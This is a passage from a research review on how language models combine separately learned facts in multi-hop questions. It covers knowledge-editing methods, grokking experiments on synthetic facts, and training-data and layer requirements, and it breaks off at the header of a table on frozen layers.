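$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \frac{1}{|S'|} \sum_{s' \in S'} \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s')) - h_t^{0}(d(s')) \rVert^2}{\lVert h_t^{0}(d(s')) \rVert^2}$$

The set $S'$ contains three other subjects of the same relation, and $h_t^{0}$ is their state in the unedited model. The loss grows when the edit changes how the network represents those people's countries. The full objective is

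$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $w$ is 3. For $t$, Shi uses the layer where the second hop finishes with the bridge, which is 24 in Qwen2.5. Training at layer 10 worked less well because the bridge drifted away from the new entity again higher up. None of the training examples is a multi-hop question.

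The distance at layer 24 fell to 0.16, which is unsurprising, since the method trains the model to reduce it. The better test is the 213 composition questions, for which the method provides no answers:

| Accuracy (stricter scoring in brackets) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own facts, before editing | 54% (35%) | 51% (30%) | 52% (37%) |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% (15%) | 30% (11%) | 30% (21%) |
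| LEGIBLE | 71% (50%) | 62% (45%) | 63% (53%) |

The usual scoring accepts the right answer anywhere in the first ten tokens, in either of two phrasings. A model could therefore write the bridge entity first and get credit for an answer it did not reach latently. The stricter scoring rejects any response that names the bridge entity or the old answer, which lowers all the scores but doesn't change their order. In comparison, the training methods CaKE, LRSD, BRACE and self-distillation scored between 11% and 38% with the usual scoring.

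Other checks make a shortcut less likely. The answers to 31 of the 213 questions appear in the training text. With those questions removed, LEGIBLE scores 66% on Qwen2.5, against 21% for fine-tuning and 53% for the model's own facts. About three quarters of the questions describe the bridge in words that LEGIBLE did not train on, and it does about as well on these. The advantage also holds for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters (78%, against 61% for its own facts) and on the RippleEdits questions in which the new fact comes first.

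The method still damages other knowledge. After a single edit, Qwen2.5 keeps 66% of its correct answers about the same relation for other subjects, and Llama 3 keeps 46%. This is better than plain fine-tuning but would be a serious problem for anyone updating a deployed model.

### What kind of representation works

Shi also tried other targets for the bridge, keeping everything else unchanged. Pulling it towards the vector that makes the model say the new entity's name gave 22–23% across the three models, and pulling it towards the name's input embedding gave 25–27%. Only states that the model had formed by reading the name worked well.

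This refines the original idea about input and output. The second hop seems to need the lower layers' processed version of the bridge, not the raw input word. A state that leads the model to say a name can still be useful for lookup. Shi took the state that forms when a model is about to copy a name from earlier in its prompt, and using it as the target gave 67% on Qwen2.5.

AlphaEdit, a method with a different design, gives some independent support. It writes a new fact into the early MLP layers at the subject's name and never trains the bridge description directly. In Qwen2.5, it still brought the bridge closer to the new entity than to the old one in 68% of the layers that matter, and it answered 53% of the composition questions correctly. A weak version of LEGIBLE that moved the bridge about as far scored 51%.

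A fact taught in a few minutes can compose better than one learned in pretraining, partly because LEGIBLE trains the bridge state directly and pretraining does not. Models' own facts seem to have a milder form of the same weakness. When Shi replaced the bridge state in unedited models with the state for the correct entity, accuracy on one phrasing rose from 51% to 68% in Qwen2.5. Using LEGIBLE to rewrite facts the model already knew also helped it combine them with other facts, including through relations that the training had not used. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) similarly divides facts that models already know into "active" ones, which support further generalization, and "inert" ones, which models can only recall.

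### Whether this explains the failure on two new facts

In each of the 213 questions behind Shi's composition score, the edited fact leads to a real entity the model already knows something about, so the score never tests a pair of new facts. Some MQuAKE cases do edit both facts, and LEGIBLE answers 85% to 89% of them correctly, but the final answer is then a word from the training text. Because Shi trains on one case at a time, the model has very few newly learned answers to choose from and could often guess correctly without combining the facts. Balesni and colleagues taught hundreds of cities at once, which made such guessing useless.

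Shi ran only the semi-synthetic version of the benchmark by Balesni and colleagues. LEGIBLE scored 49% on Llama 3 and 41% on Qwen2.5, compared with 17% and 11% for plain fine-tuning. Before learning any of the invented facts, the models had answered 8% and 9% of these questions correctly, presumably by guessing. Plain fine-tuning therefore added only about 9 points on Llama and 2 on Qwen, and its raw scores seem to overstate its success on such pairs.

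The original failure was total when both facts were invented. LEGIBLE has not been tested in that case, and it is not obvious that it would work. The method needs as its target the state that the model forms when it reads a familiar entity's name. From the state for "Latvia", the model can already retrieve a language, a capital and a head of state. It can retrieve nothing about a person's birthplace from the state for "Hay" until it has learned the second fact in a form that connects to that state. This fits the forum reader's suggestion that semi-synthetic pairs can work because the bridge entity is familiar. If the bridge state is close to the state for a familiar entity, the rest of the network can use it. In Shi's tests, fine-tuned models answered more often when the bridge was closer to the new entity in most of the relevant layers.

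The best evidence on combining two newly taught facts supports a somewhat different diagnosis. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six models pairs of obscure facts from biomedical and academic databases. For example, they taught that a certain protein is expressed in embryos and that a certain drug targets that protein, then asked which drug targets proteins expressed in embryos. The models recalled at least 97% of the individual facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the two-hop questions correctly.

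Dai and colleagues then copied the hidden state at the starting entity ("embryo") from one layer to another, using a form of back-patching that can also move states to higher layers. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%, so the useful information must already have been in the network. Copying states from an unrelated fact helped far less, reaching 15% to 19% on the Qwen models, compared with 44% to 54% for the real copies.

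The most useful states came from both early and late layers and worked when inserted into the middle layers. Dai and colleagues infer that fine-tuning stores a new fact at the two ends of the network and misses the middle layers, where the second step happens. The fact appearing too late cannot be the only problem, because moving an early state to a later layer also helped. Dai and colleagues agree with Shi that the middle layers lack a usable representation of the new fact, but they attribute this to where the information is stored, while Shi attributes it to what the bridge state resembles. Even with the best choice of layers, the model still failed on about half or more of the questions.

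## Why training on single facts leaves the second step untrained

Shi and Dai and colleagues studied pretrained models, where a new fact is added to a vast number of others that nobody has listed. A small transformer trained from scratch on invented facts avoids this problem because the researcher chooses every example. The researcher therefore knows which facts the network has seen, and whether it saw them alone, as the first hop of a two-hop example, or as the second. A fact's role in training largely determines whether the network can later combine it with another.

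### Four kinds of test question

Suppose a network learns six single facts about a woman called Clara. She is Ada's boss, Bruno's boss and Grace's sister. Her doctor is Dev, her lawyer is Farah and her landlord is Emil. The training data also contain the two-hop examples "Ada's boss's lawyer is Farah" and "Grace's sister's doctor is Dev".

A fact is "in" if it forms part of at least one trained two-hop example, and "out" if the network has seen it only by itself. The facts about Ada's boss and Clara's doctor are in, while those about Bruno's boss and Clara's landlord are out. They combine into four questions, none of which appears in training:

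| Type (first fact, second fact) | Question | Answer | Ordinary transformer after very long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-in | Who is Ada's boss's doctor? | Dev | Nearly always right |
| Out-in | Who is Bruno's boss's doctor? | Dev | Usually right |
| In-out | Who is Ada's boss's landlord? | Emil | Almost always wrong |
| Out-out | Who is Bruno's boss's landlord? | Emil | Almost always wrong |

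The four-way split comes from *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The last column summarizes the results that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports for thousands of invented facts.

The held-out facts about Russ and Hay were out-out. The semi-synthetic pairs, in which a new fact leads to a familiar one, resemble out-in, and Llama could combine the facts in some of these pairs.

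### Composition appears long after memorization

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, designed the experiment that the others build on. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 random facts, 40,000 in total. They randomly chose 5% of these as "out" facts, which appeared in no two-hop training examples. They then trained an 8-layer network similar to GPT-2 on all 40,000 single facts and on a sample of the two-hop examples that the other 38,000 make possible. In one main run, the sample contained 273,600 two-hop examples, or 7.2 for each of the 38,000 facts.

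Only the answer counted towards the training loss, whereas language models learn to predict every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, networks composed facts almost perfectly when trained on answers alone, but when they had to predict every token, their accuracy rose and then declined.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network of Wang and colleagues got more than 99% of its training examples right. Its accuracy on new in-in questions had not exceeded 9.2%, so it had mostly memorized the examples. With about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all new in-in questions correctly. Such improvement long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking. But accuracy on out-out questions was still zero after 2 million steps.

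How quickly the network learned to compose depended on the ratio of two-hop examples to single facts. With 18 two-hop examples for each "in" fact, it reached 96.7% on new in-in questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no real difference, and larger networks needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same way. None of these changes helped with out-out questions.

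Wang and colleagues explain the delay in generalizing by how much each solution has to store. A network that memorizes everything must store 313,600 items, made up of 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. A network that combines facts needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Memorizing is quicker to learn, but weight decay continually shrinks the weights during training, which favours the solution that stores less. Raising the ratio of two-hop answers to single facts gives a memorizing network more to store without raising the limit of 80,000 for one that combines facts. Consistent with this explanation, the network generalized sooner when Wang and colleagues increased the weight decay.

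### Two copies for composition, one for comparison

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and patching to locate the two hops in the trained network. In the example, layers up to 5 find Clara at the word "boss", and the layers above combine Clara with "doctor" to find Dev. The bridge entity was readable at layer 5 throughout the long delay, but it had very little effect on the answer at first because the network was slow to develop the second lookup.

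The upper layers therefore need their own copy of the fact that Clara's doctor is Dev. Training on "Grace's sister's doctor is Dev" pushes the network to store one there. No two-hop example uses the fact about Clara's landlord, so the network can fit all its training data with that fact stored only in the lower layers. When Wang and colleagues examined out-out questions, the network still represented the right bridge entity at layer 5, but the layers above lacked the second fact.

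Comparison questions do not have this problem. Wang and colleagues trained another network on 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, such as age, and on comparisons stating whether one entity is younger than, older than or the same age as another. They kept 10% of the single facts out of the comparisons. The network again generalized only after a long delay, but this time it could also compare two entities whose ages had appeared in training only as single facts.

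To decide whether Ada is older than Bruno, a network can retrieve both ages at the same time in its lower layers, because neither lookup depends on the other, and then compare them in its upper layers. It needs only one copy of each fact, and it stores the out facts in the same place as the in facts.

In a harder version, Wang and colleagues withheld the ages of the out entities, so the network had to infer how they compared from their comparisons with other entities. It got 99.3% right. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models in early 2024, received the facts in their prompts and scored between 11% and 37%, where guessing would give 33%. Storing facts in the weights therefore does not prevent complex reasoning if the network can retrieve them in parallel.

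### Why a new first hop works

Wang and colleagues tested only in-in and out-out questions. Ye and colleagues added the mixed types and found that the network began to answer out-in questions after a further, slower phase of training. It never learned to answer questions whose second fact was an out fact.

Ye and colleagues also showed that it matters whether a fact appears as a first or second hop in training. They trained a network on some facts only as single facts and as first hops, never as second hops. The network then failed on all questions that needed these facts as second hops, while its performance on other questions did not change. The more often a fact appeared as a second hop in training, the sooner the network could use it as one. So to answer the question about Ada's boss's doctor, the network must have been trained on the fact about Clara's doctor as a second hop, as it was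 in the example about Grace's sister.

The first hop needs less help because of word order. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at "boss" is the same in "Bruno's boss" and "Bruno's boss's doctor". Learning the single fact therefore also shapes the state that the two-hop question will use. The second hop has no such overlap. In the single fact about Clara's landlord, Clara's name enters the network at the bottom layer, but the two-hop question doesn't name her, so she is represented only by a hidden state partway up.

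This explanation depends on the sentence naming the first relation before the second. English often reverses the order, as in "the landlord of the boss of Bruno", where "landlord" can affect every later state. The advantage for new first hops may be weaker in such sentences.

Success on out-in questions also requires plenty of in facts. The network succeeded when 80% of the facts were in facts, but not when only 50% or 30% were. It also failed when Ye and colleagues removed the single versions of the in facts. They conclude that the states produced by out facts gradually come to resemble those produced by in facts about the same entity, and that the network does not learn a general rule for using new first hops. In three-hop questions, the network could likewise handle an out fact only as the first hop. A larger network, with 1.5 billion parameters, also learned to answer out-in questions,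 though its accuracy fluctuated considerably.

The small networks of Johnston and colleagues showed no such transfer, perhaps because of the length of training or the mix of facts.

### A readable bridge may still be unusable

While the network of Ye and colleagues was still memorizing, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity for 92% of the in facts, although the network could not yet compose them. In the next phase, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity for 81% of the out facts, and a second method, which let the network process the hidden state further, recovered it for 99%. The network still failed on out-in questions. Finding the bridge entity in a pretrained model's hidden states is therefore weak evidence that the model can use it.

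Accuracy was much more closely correlated with how similar the network's states for a bridge entity were when it reached that entity from different facts. Zhang and colleagues tested this similarity by swapping states. In the question about Grace's sister's doctor, for example, they would replace the state at "sister" after layer 5 with the state at "boss" from "Ada's boss". Both states should represent Clara, so the answer should still be Dev.

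The network might already have begun to represent the answer at the word "doctor" before the swap. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the state at that word with one from a question that had a different answer. In a separate control, replacing the bridge state with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the network was using that state.

Early in training, swaps rarely preserved the right answer. Swaps using states from in facts began to work as accuracy on in-in questions rose. Those using states from out facts, such as "Bruno's boss", began to work later, as accuracy on out-in questions rose. By the end of training, the network could produce a usable state for Clara from either kind of fact.

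### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

The remaining failures must therefore arise in the second hop. Zhang and colleagues trace them to what the upper layers do when the network learns a single fact. To complete "Clara's landlord is", the lower layers process Clara's name and retrieve Emil by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to turn the state for Emil into his name. In the two-hop question, the upper layers receive a state for Clara instead and must retrieve Emil from it.

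If the upper layers merely translate a state into an output, the same simple transformation should work for every single fact. Zhang and colleagues looked for a matrix $W$ such that

$$h^{L} \approx W h^{\ell}$$

where $h^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at the relation after layer $\ell$, and $h^{L}$ is the state at the same position after the last layer. They fitted $W$ on some single facts and tested it on others. From layer 5 onward, it predicted the final states almost perfectly. On two-hop questions the fit from layer 5 was much worse, as one would expect if the upper layers were still bringing in information about the bridge entity and looking up the answer.

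A poor linear fit could have other causes, so they also blocked attention in groups of three layers. For single facts, preventing the relation from attending to the entity badly hurt performance in the lower layers but had very little effect in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, preventing the second relation from attending to the bridge entity had almost no effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy almost to zero in layers 6 to 8.

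Training on a single fact teaches the lower layers to look it up, but nothing in that training requires the upper layers to learn the same lookup. Wang and colleagues describe this gap as a missing copy of the fact.

### Training or sharing the second lookup

If this diagnosis is right, training only the upper layers should repair the failure. Zhang and colleagues took a network that had already learned to answer in-in and out-in questions and collected its layer-5 states for each entity and relation from the trained two-hop examples. They fed pairs of these states directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the correct answer, such as "Emil" for the pair "Clara" and "landlord". They gave the network no new two-hop examples, and alternated this training with ordinary training so that the network would keep its other abilities.

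Accuracy on in-out and out-out questions improved substantially within 7,750 steps, compared with the 3.5 million steps of ordinary training that came before. But the method takes its state for Clara from two-hop examples in which she was the bridge, so in this form it would not work for someone like Hay, who was never a bridge in training.

The other repair is to use the same weights for both hops. In an 8-layer network, layers 5 to 8 become a second pass through layers 1 to 4, so a fact stored once is available in both passes. Wang and colleagues had already seen this improve accuracy on out-out questions, though much more slowly than on in-in questions. Zhang and colleagues tested all four types:

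| Accuracy | In-in | Out-in | In-out | Out-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-style network, invented facts | about 100% | over 80% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Shared layers, GPT-style, invented facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Shared layers, Llama-style, invented facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| Shared layers, GPT-style, Wikidata facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Shared layers, Llama-style, Wikidata facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

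The Wikidata facts concern 100 well-connected people and the entities linked to them. Zhang and colleagues chose this part of the database because it offers enough two-hop examples per fact. They let no answer occur more than 20% of the time for the same pair of relations, but guessing a common answer could still account for some of the scores on real facts.

Sharing layers made the bridge state resemble the state the network forms when it processes the entity's name. The cosine similarity between the bridge state after layer 5 and the name's state after layer 1 was 0.81, compared with about 0 in the ordinary network. The second pass can therefore process the bridge state much as it would process the name.

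Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit without sharing weights. They fed the input embeddings of single facts directly into layer 5, which trained the upper half to look up facts from names. Accuracy on in-out questions rose to nearly 100%, which supports the diagnosis. But accuracy on out-in questions fell from over 80% to about 6%, and accuracy on out-out questions was only about 4%. Training the two halves separately on single facts raised these scores to 25% and 15%. A complete solution has to teach the second lookup without disturbing the states the first one produces.

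Shared layers are less effective when the entities are new to two-hop questions. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a fact may be missing from the two-hop training examples, but the people in it usually appear in other two-hop examples. *DiscoLoop* uses two separate sets of 500 entities and draws its two-hop training examples from only one of them. An ordinary looped transformer was far from perfect on this task, especially on entities from the other set, which is why later looped designs also change what passes from one loop to the next. Russ and Hay were also new in this sense, because they appeared in no two-hop training examples. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same problem in natural-language text. None of the types of training data they added helped with people who had never appeared in a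 compositional example.

### Putting single facts where the second hop happens

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) kept the network's ordinary layers and changed only the training data. Their two-hop questions have three tokens, such as "Ada, boss, landlord". They repeated each single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, as in "placeholder, Clara, landlord", so that "landlord" was in the same position as in the two-hop question. No two-hop example used an out fact.

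In a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, the network eventually answered all the out-out questions. When only some of the out facts appeared in the new format, it learned to answer only some of them. The method failed when only the out facts appeared in the new format, so the network apparently needs training on the in facts in both formats to connect the new format with what it has learned about composition. The method also failed, even on in-in questions, when the training data contained no two-hop examples.

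The reason the placeholder helps is not obvious, because the lower layers could still find Emil from Clara's name, leaving the upper layers with nothing to look up. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format leads the network to process in and out facts the same way, but they did not examine its internal states. With 2,000 entities, accuracy rose much more slowly and had not reached 100% when training ended. Ordinary sentences also have no fixed position for the second hop, so the method may not transfer directly to language models.

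### Why repeating the bridge can connect two facts

Lin and colleagues' identity bridge, an added training example such as "Clara" followed by "Clara", can work without any two-hop examples. Their main tests included none in training, so every two-hop question was out-out, meaning that neither of its facts had appeared in a two-hop training example.

To explain this, Lin and colleagues analysed a much simpler network, in which every input token has a row of scores with one score for each possible output. The network adds up the rows for the tokens in the question:

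$$f(X) = \sum_{t} W_{x_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $W_{x_t}$ is its row of scores. The relations mostly select the type of answer, since "boss" raises the scores of all the bosses and "doctor" raises those of all the doctors. For the question "Ada, boss, doctor", the higher score for Dev than for other doctors has to come from Ada's row.

A simplified calculation with two rows and two outputs shows how it could get there:

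| | Score for "Clara" | Score for "Dev" |
|---|---|---|
| Row for "Ada" | 1 | $x$ |
| Row for "Clara" | $s$ | 1 |

The two single facts determine the scores of 1, and the identity bridge determines $s$. No training example determines $x$, the link from Ada to Dev that the two-hop question needs.

Many values of $x$ would fit the training data, but gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. This is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is low when the rows share a pattern. For this table it is

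$$\sqrt{2 + x^2 + s^2 + 2\,|1 - sx|}$$

Without the identity bridge, no training example requires $s$ to be positive. If $s = 0$, the norm is smallest when $x = 0$, so Ada's row does not favour Dev. With the identity bridge, the input "Clara" alone must produce "Clara" and not "Dev", so $s$ has to be greater than 1. If $s = 2$, the norm is smallest at $x = 0.5$, where it is 2.5, compared with 2.83 at $x = 0$. Ada's row is then (1, 0.5), half of Clara's row, (2, 1). This links Ada to Dev, although no training example mentioned them together.

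This calculation leaves out the relations and all the other people, but Lin and colleagues' proofs include them. They prove that, given a large number of entities, one relation per hop and one technical assumption, the right answer gets the highest score on every two-hop question with the identity bridge, but not without it.

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes the same effect as a kind of analogy. It proves that a simplified transformer gives similar internal representations to entities that share a property, so a further property learned for one can transfer to the other. With the identity bridge, "Ada's boss" and "Clara" both lead to "Clara", so their representations become similar and what the network learns about Clara's doctor also applies to Ada's boss. In the general case, transfer worked when the network learned the shared property first or learned everything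 together, but not when it learned the further property first.

The simplified network links Ada directly to Dev, and the word "boss" has almost no effect on the answer. If Ada also has a sister with a different doctor, Ada's row will favour both doctors. This explains why Lin and colleagues' networks became less accurate with more first-hop relations. Venuto and Venuto tried a version of the identity bridge in their own setting, where 20 relations could appear in either position, and it scored zero without two-hop examples.

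Lin and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy with stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights. The hidden state for a first-hop question, such as "Ada's boss", then moved closer to the state for the bridge entity's name, which looks more like an intermediate step than a direct link.

### How far this carries to pretrained models

To check that pretrained models already have something like an identity bridge, Lin and colleagues asked versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, to repeat the names of bridge entities. The models did so reliably. But a model can use attention to copy a name from the prompt without forming a state that its upper layers could use to look up a fact. This may be one reason the ability to repeat names was not enough for Llama.

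Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts, then looked for direct links using prompts that left out the first relation. For a question about where a novel's author was born, for example, the prompt was the novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". With these prompts, fine-tuning made the correct answer much more probable for questions that the models got right only after fine-tuning, but only slightly more probable for questions they still got wrong.

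Direct links therefore also accompany success in pretrained models, but this does not show that the links produce the answers. A model could instead fill in the missing word "author" and reach the city through the bridge entity. To tell which happens, a researcher would have to disturb the model's internal state representing the author and check whether the model still names the right city.

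## How much training data composition requires

The small networks described so far could usually use a fact as the second hop only after training on two-hop examples that used it that way. Real training text cannot contain such an example for every fact, so it matters how many examples a model needs and whether they help with facts and people that the examples leave out.

### One hundred thousand invented people

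Karmim and colleagues studied this in ordinary sentences about 100,000 invented people, divided into two groups of 50,000. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, and one friend and one enemy from the same group. A biography states these facts one at a time, in five wordings. The pretraining text also contained two-hop statements about one group, called the exposed group. The held-out group appeared only in biographies, so none of its members was the start, bridge or end of a two-hop statement.

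They trained a GPT-2 network with 124 million parameters from scratch on nine different mixtures of text. Some two-hop statements left out the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"), while others named it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). Some were sentences and others were structured triples. The researchers then fine-tuned each network on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group:

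| Two-hop text in pretraining | Exposed group, two-hop questions | Held-out group, single facts | Held-out group, two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Sentences that omit the bridge | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Triples that omit the bridge | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and triples | 76% | 82% | 1% |

The small network improved only when its training data included statements that omitted the bridge, and only on the people those statements described. When Delia Crane's name is in the sentence, the model can predict "Ashford" from her name, so training never requires it to identify her internally. Llama had beaten chance when both facts about Russ and Hay appeared in one document, but the small network did not improve when both facts appeared in one sentence.

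Single-fact scores are probably low in some rows because two-hop text made up 70% of each training batch, leaving less room for biographies. Poor recall of single facts does not explain the failure to compose, because a Llama-style network of about the same size, trained on triples that omit the bridge, recalled 99% of the held-out group's single facts but answered only 1% of its two-hop questions. Fine-tuning all the weights on two-hop questions reduced accuracy on the held-out group's single facts to 1%.

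The success with the exposed group is weak evidence of composition, because the two-hop statements covered the whole group, including the people kept for testing. A model that has read that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford can answer a question about the friend's birthplace by remembering that sentence. Two other results suggest that the model did this. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2% even for exposed people. With triples that omit the bridge, the model answered 71% of all two-hop questions correctly, but only 51% of those for which it also got both single facts right. If it had built its answers from the single facts, knowing both should have helped. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the added text taught associations about particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts.

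Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to two-hop text in pretraining is necessary for latent composition. Their experiment supports this for the nine mixtures they tried, but other training data can also produce latent composition. Models trained with Venuto and Venuto's placeholder format combined held-out facts that had not appeared in any two-hop example. In Venuto and Venuto's larger world of 2,000 entities, this failed when only some of the held-out facts appeared in that format. The people in their held-out facts could also appear in other two-hop examples, while the people in Karmim and colleagues' held-out group never did.

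### The cost of each additional hop

Stating every combined fact would take a lot of training data. Karmim and colleagues' exposed group has 400,000 single facts and 800,000 two-hop facts, and the number of combined facts doubles with each further hop because everyone has both a friend and an enemy. A network that learns a general way to combine facts should need only a sample of these combinations.

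*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how large that sample has to be. The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 network from scratch on profiles of invented people and on questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?", each followed by only the answer. They used two sets of people. The larger set has 500 people in five tiers of 100. Twenty relations link each person in the lower four tiers to people in the next tier up, and every question starts in the lowest tier. The smaller set has 250 people and 10 relations.

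The test questions were new combinations of the same facts. The table gives the smallest number of training questions, among the amounts tried, with which the network answered at least 80% of them correctly:

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller world, training questions | 4,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Share of all possible questions | 80% | 40% | 16% |
| Larger world, training questions | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
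| Share of all possible questions | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. Each additional hop multiplied the data requirement by 10 in the larger world and by 4 or 5 in the smaller one. Three points on a coarse scale cannot establish an exact curve, and the two-hop figures may be too high because the researchers tried no smaller amounts. The increase is still steep, though slower than the growth in possible questions, which multiply by 20 with each hop in the larger world. Neither starting from a pretrained GPT-2 nor using networks with up to 770 million parameters lowered the requirement.

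Questions with more hops require more training data, and the need to see each fact more often does not fully explain why. In the larger world, 2,000 facts can serve as any given hop, so with 20,000 two-hop questions, each fact appears in about 10 on average. With a million four-hop questions, each appears in about 500, yet the network answered only 6.3% of new four-hop questions correctly and needed two million training questions to succeed.

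Yao and colleagues attribute the data requirement to the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation for the first hop and one for the second, the network learned four-hop questions from just 20,000 examples. As they allowed more relations, the number of examples required rose rapidly. However, fixing the first two relations also means that each starting person always leads to the same person two tiers up, so the network could learn that link directly and skip a hop. The experiment therefore does not completely separate the effect of the number of combinations from that of the number of steps.

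### Why longer chains need more layers

In the network trained on two million four-hop questions, earlier bridge entities had their main effect in lower layers. Yao and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the last token with one from a question that had a different bridge entity at one hop and the same entities at every other hop. Changing the first bridge entity had the most effect in layer 1, changing the second had the most effect in layers 2 and 3, and changing later ones had the most effect in higher layers.

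If each hop takes its own layers, a shallow network should run out of them. Yao and colleagues checked this in the smaller world, using amounts of data that were sufficient for the 12-layer network:

| Accuracy | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Each additional hop required about one more layer to pass 90%. They also prove a lower bound on the number of layers $L$ for questions with $k$ hops:

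$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $d$ the length of the hidden state and $H$ the number of attention heads per layer. The proof relies on word order. In "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?", the relations come before the name, so the network processes them without access to the name. The last four tokens, from the name onward, can receive information about the relations only through attention, which carries at most $4LpdH$ bits to those tokens.

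The proof assumes that the attention weights do not depend on the name. The same bits must then be enough to answer the question for every name, so they have to identify the whole chain of relations. Yao and colleagues construct two relations that can produce at least $(3/2)^k$ different chains of length $k$, each with its own pattern of answers. Telling these chains apart takes more than $k/2$ bits. Setting $4LpdH \geq k/2$ gives the bound.

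The bound grows linearly with the number of hops, but it is far too weak to explain the results in the table. For GPT-2 with 12 heads, hidden states of 768 numbers and 16-bit precision, $8pdH$ is about 1.2 million, so the theorem would require a second layer only for questions with more than a million hops. The evidence that four hops need about five layers comes from the experiment, and training on more data might reduce the number of layers needed.

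### What a curriculum saves

A curriculum presents easy examples before hard ones. Yao and colleagues first trained the network on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, and finally four-hop ones. In the larger world, this reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from two million to 100,000. Including the 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, the total was 232,000, almost nine times fewer than without the curriculum. For three-hop questions, the requirement fell from 200,000 to 40,000, plus the 32,000 two-hop questions.

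The easy questions had to come first. When the network received the same mixture of easy and hard questions from the beginning, it still needed two million four-hop questions. With a curriculum, the network learned the early hops first and built the later ones on top of them, whereas without one, the parts that handle the first three hops emerged at about the same time, around training step 17,000. Even with the curriculum, the data requirement grew with the number of hops, but more slowly.

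*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for such savings. It studies a related task in which a network must learn $k$ rearrangements of $N$ items and combine them with others given in the input. When trained only on final answers, a broad class of learning methods with limited computing time need a number of examples that grows exponentially with $k$. With a suitable curriculum, the number grows only polynomially in $N$ and $k$.

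The network in that proof also needs far fewer layers, in proportion to $\log k$ instead of $k$. Each layer joins two chains computed by the previous layer, so chain length doubles with each layer. This is consistent with the bound by Yao and colleagues, which limits the product of depth, width, precision and number of heads, so a sufficiently wide network can satisfy it with few layers. The network they trained, however, worked through the hops one after another.

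### New facts in a model that can already compose

A pretrained model may already have a way to use new facts, in which case it would need no new two-hop examples. Feng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 7B on 20 facts about invented people. In one dataset, the new fact was the first hop. The model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and then had to name the language spoken in his city. In the other, the new fact was the second hop. The model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and then had to name the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple. Balesni and colleagues had not tested this second case, where a familiar fact leads to a new one.

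The researchers measured the rank of the right answer among the 20 possible ones, rather than accuracy. A rank of 0 means the right answer was the most probable, and guessing gives an average of 9.5. After fine-tuning, the average rank was 0.0 when the new fact came first and 1.8 when it came second. OLMo could therefore use a new fact in either position, but less reliably in the second.

Feng and colleagues divide the parts of the network involved into three groups. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components turn the question into a state that can retrieve the fact, and downstream components use what is retrieved to reach the answer. They find the informative components by estimating how much the right answer's score would rise if one part of the original model received its fine-tuned weights.

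When John Doe's home was the first hop, the important changes were in early and middle MLPs at his name, and later layers at the end of the prompt supplied the language. When his office was the second hop, the important changes were in late layers at the last token, after the early and middle MLPs at the temple's name had retrieved Tokyo. Some of these late-layer changes were in attention heads, which researchers more often associate with moving facts than with storing them.

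To test whether a fact's location really determines how the model can use it, they held some of OLMo's 32 layers fixed during fine-tuning:

| Layers held fixed | Average rank, new fact first | Average rank, new fact second |
|---|---|---|
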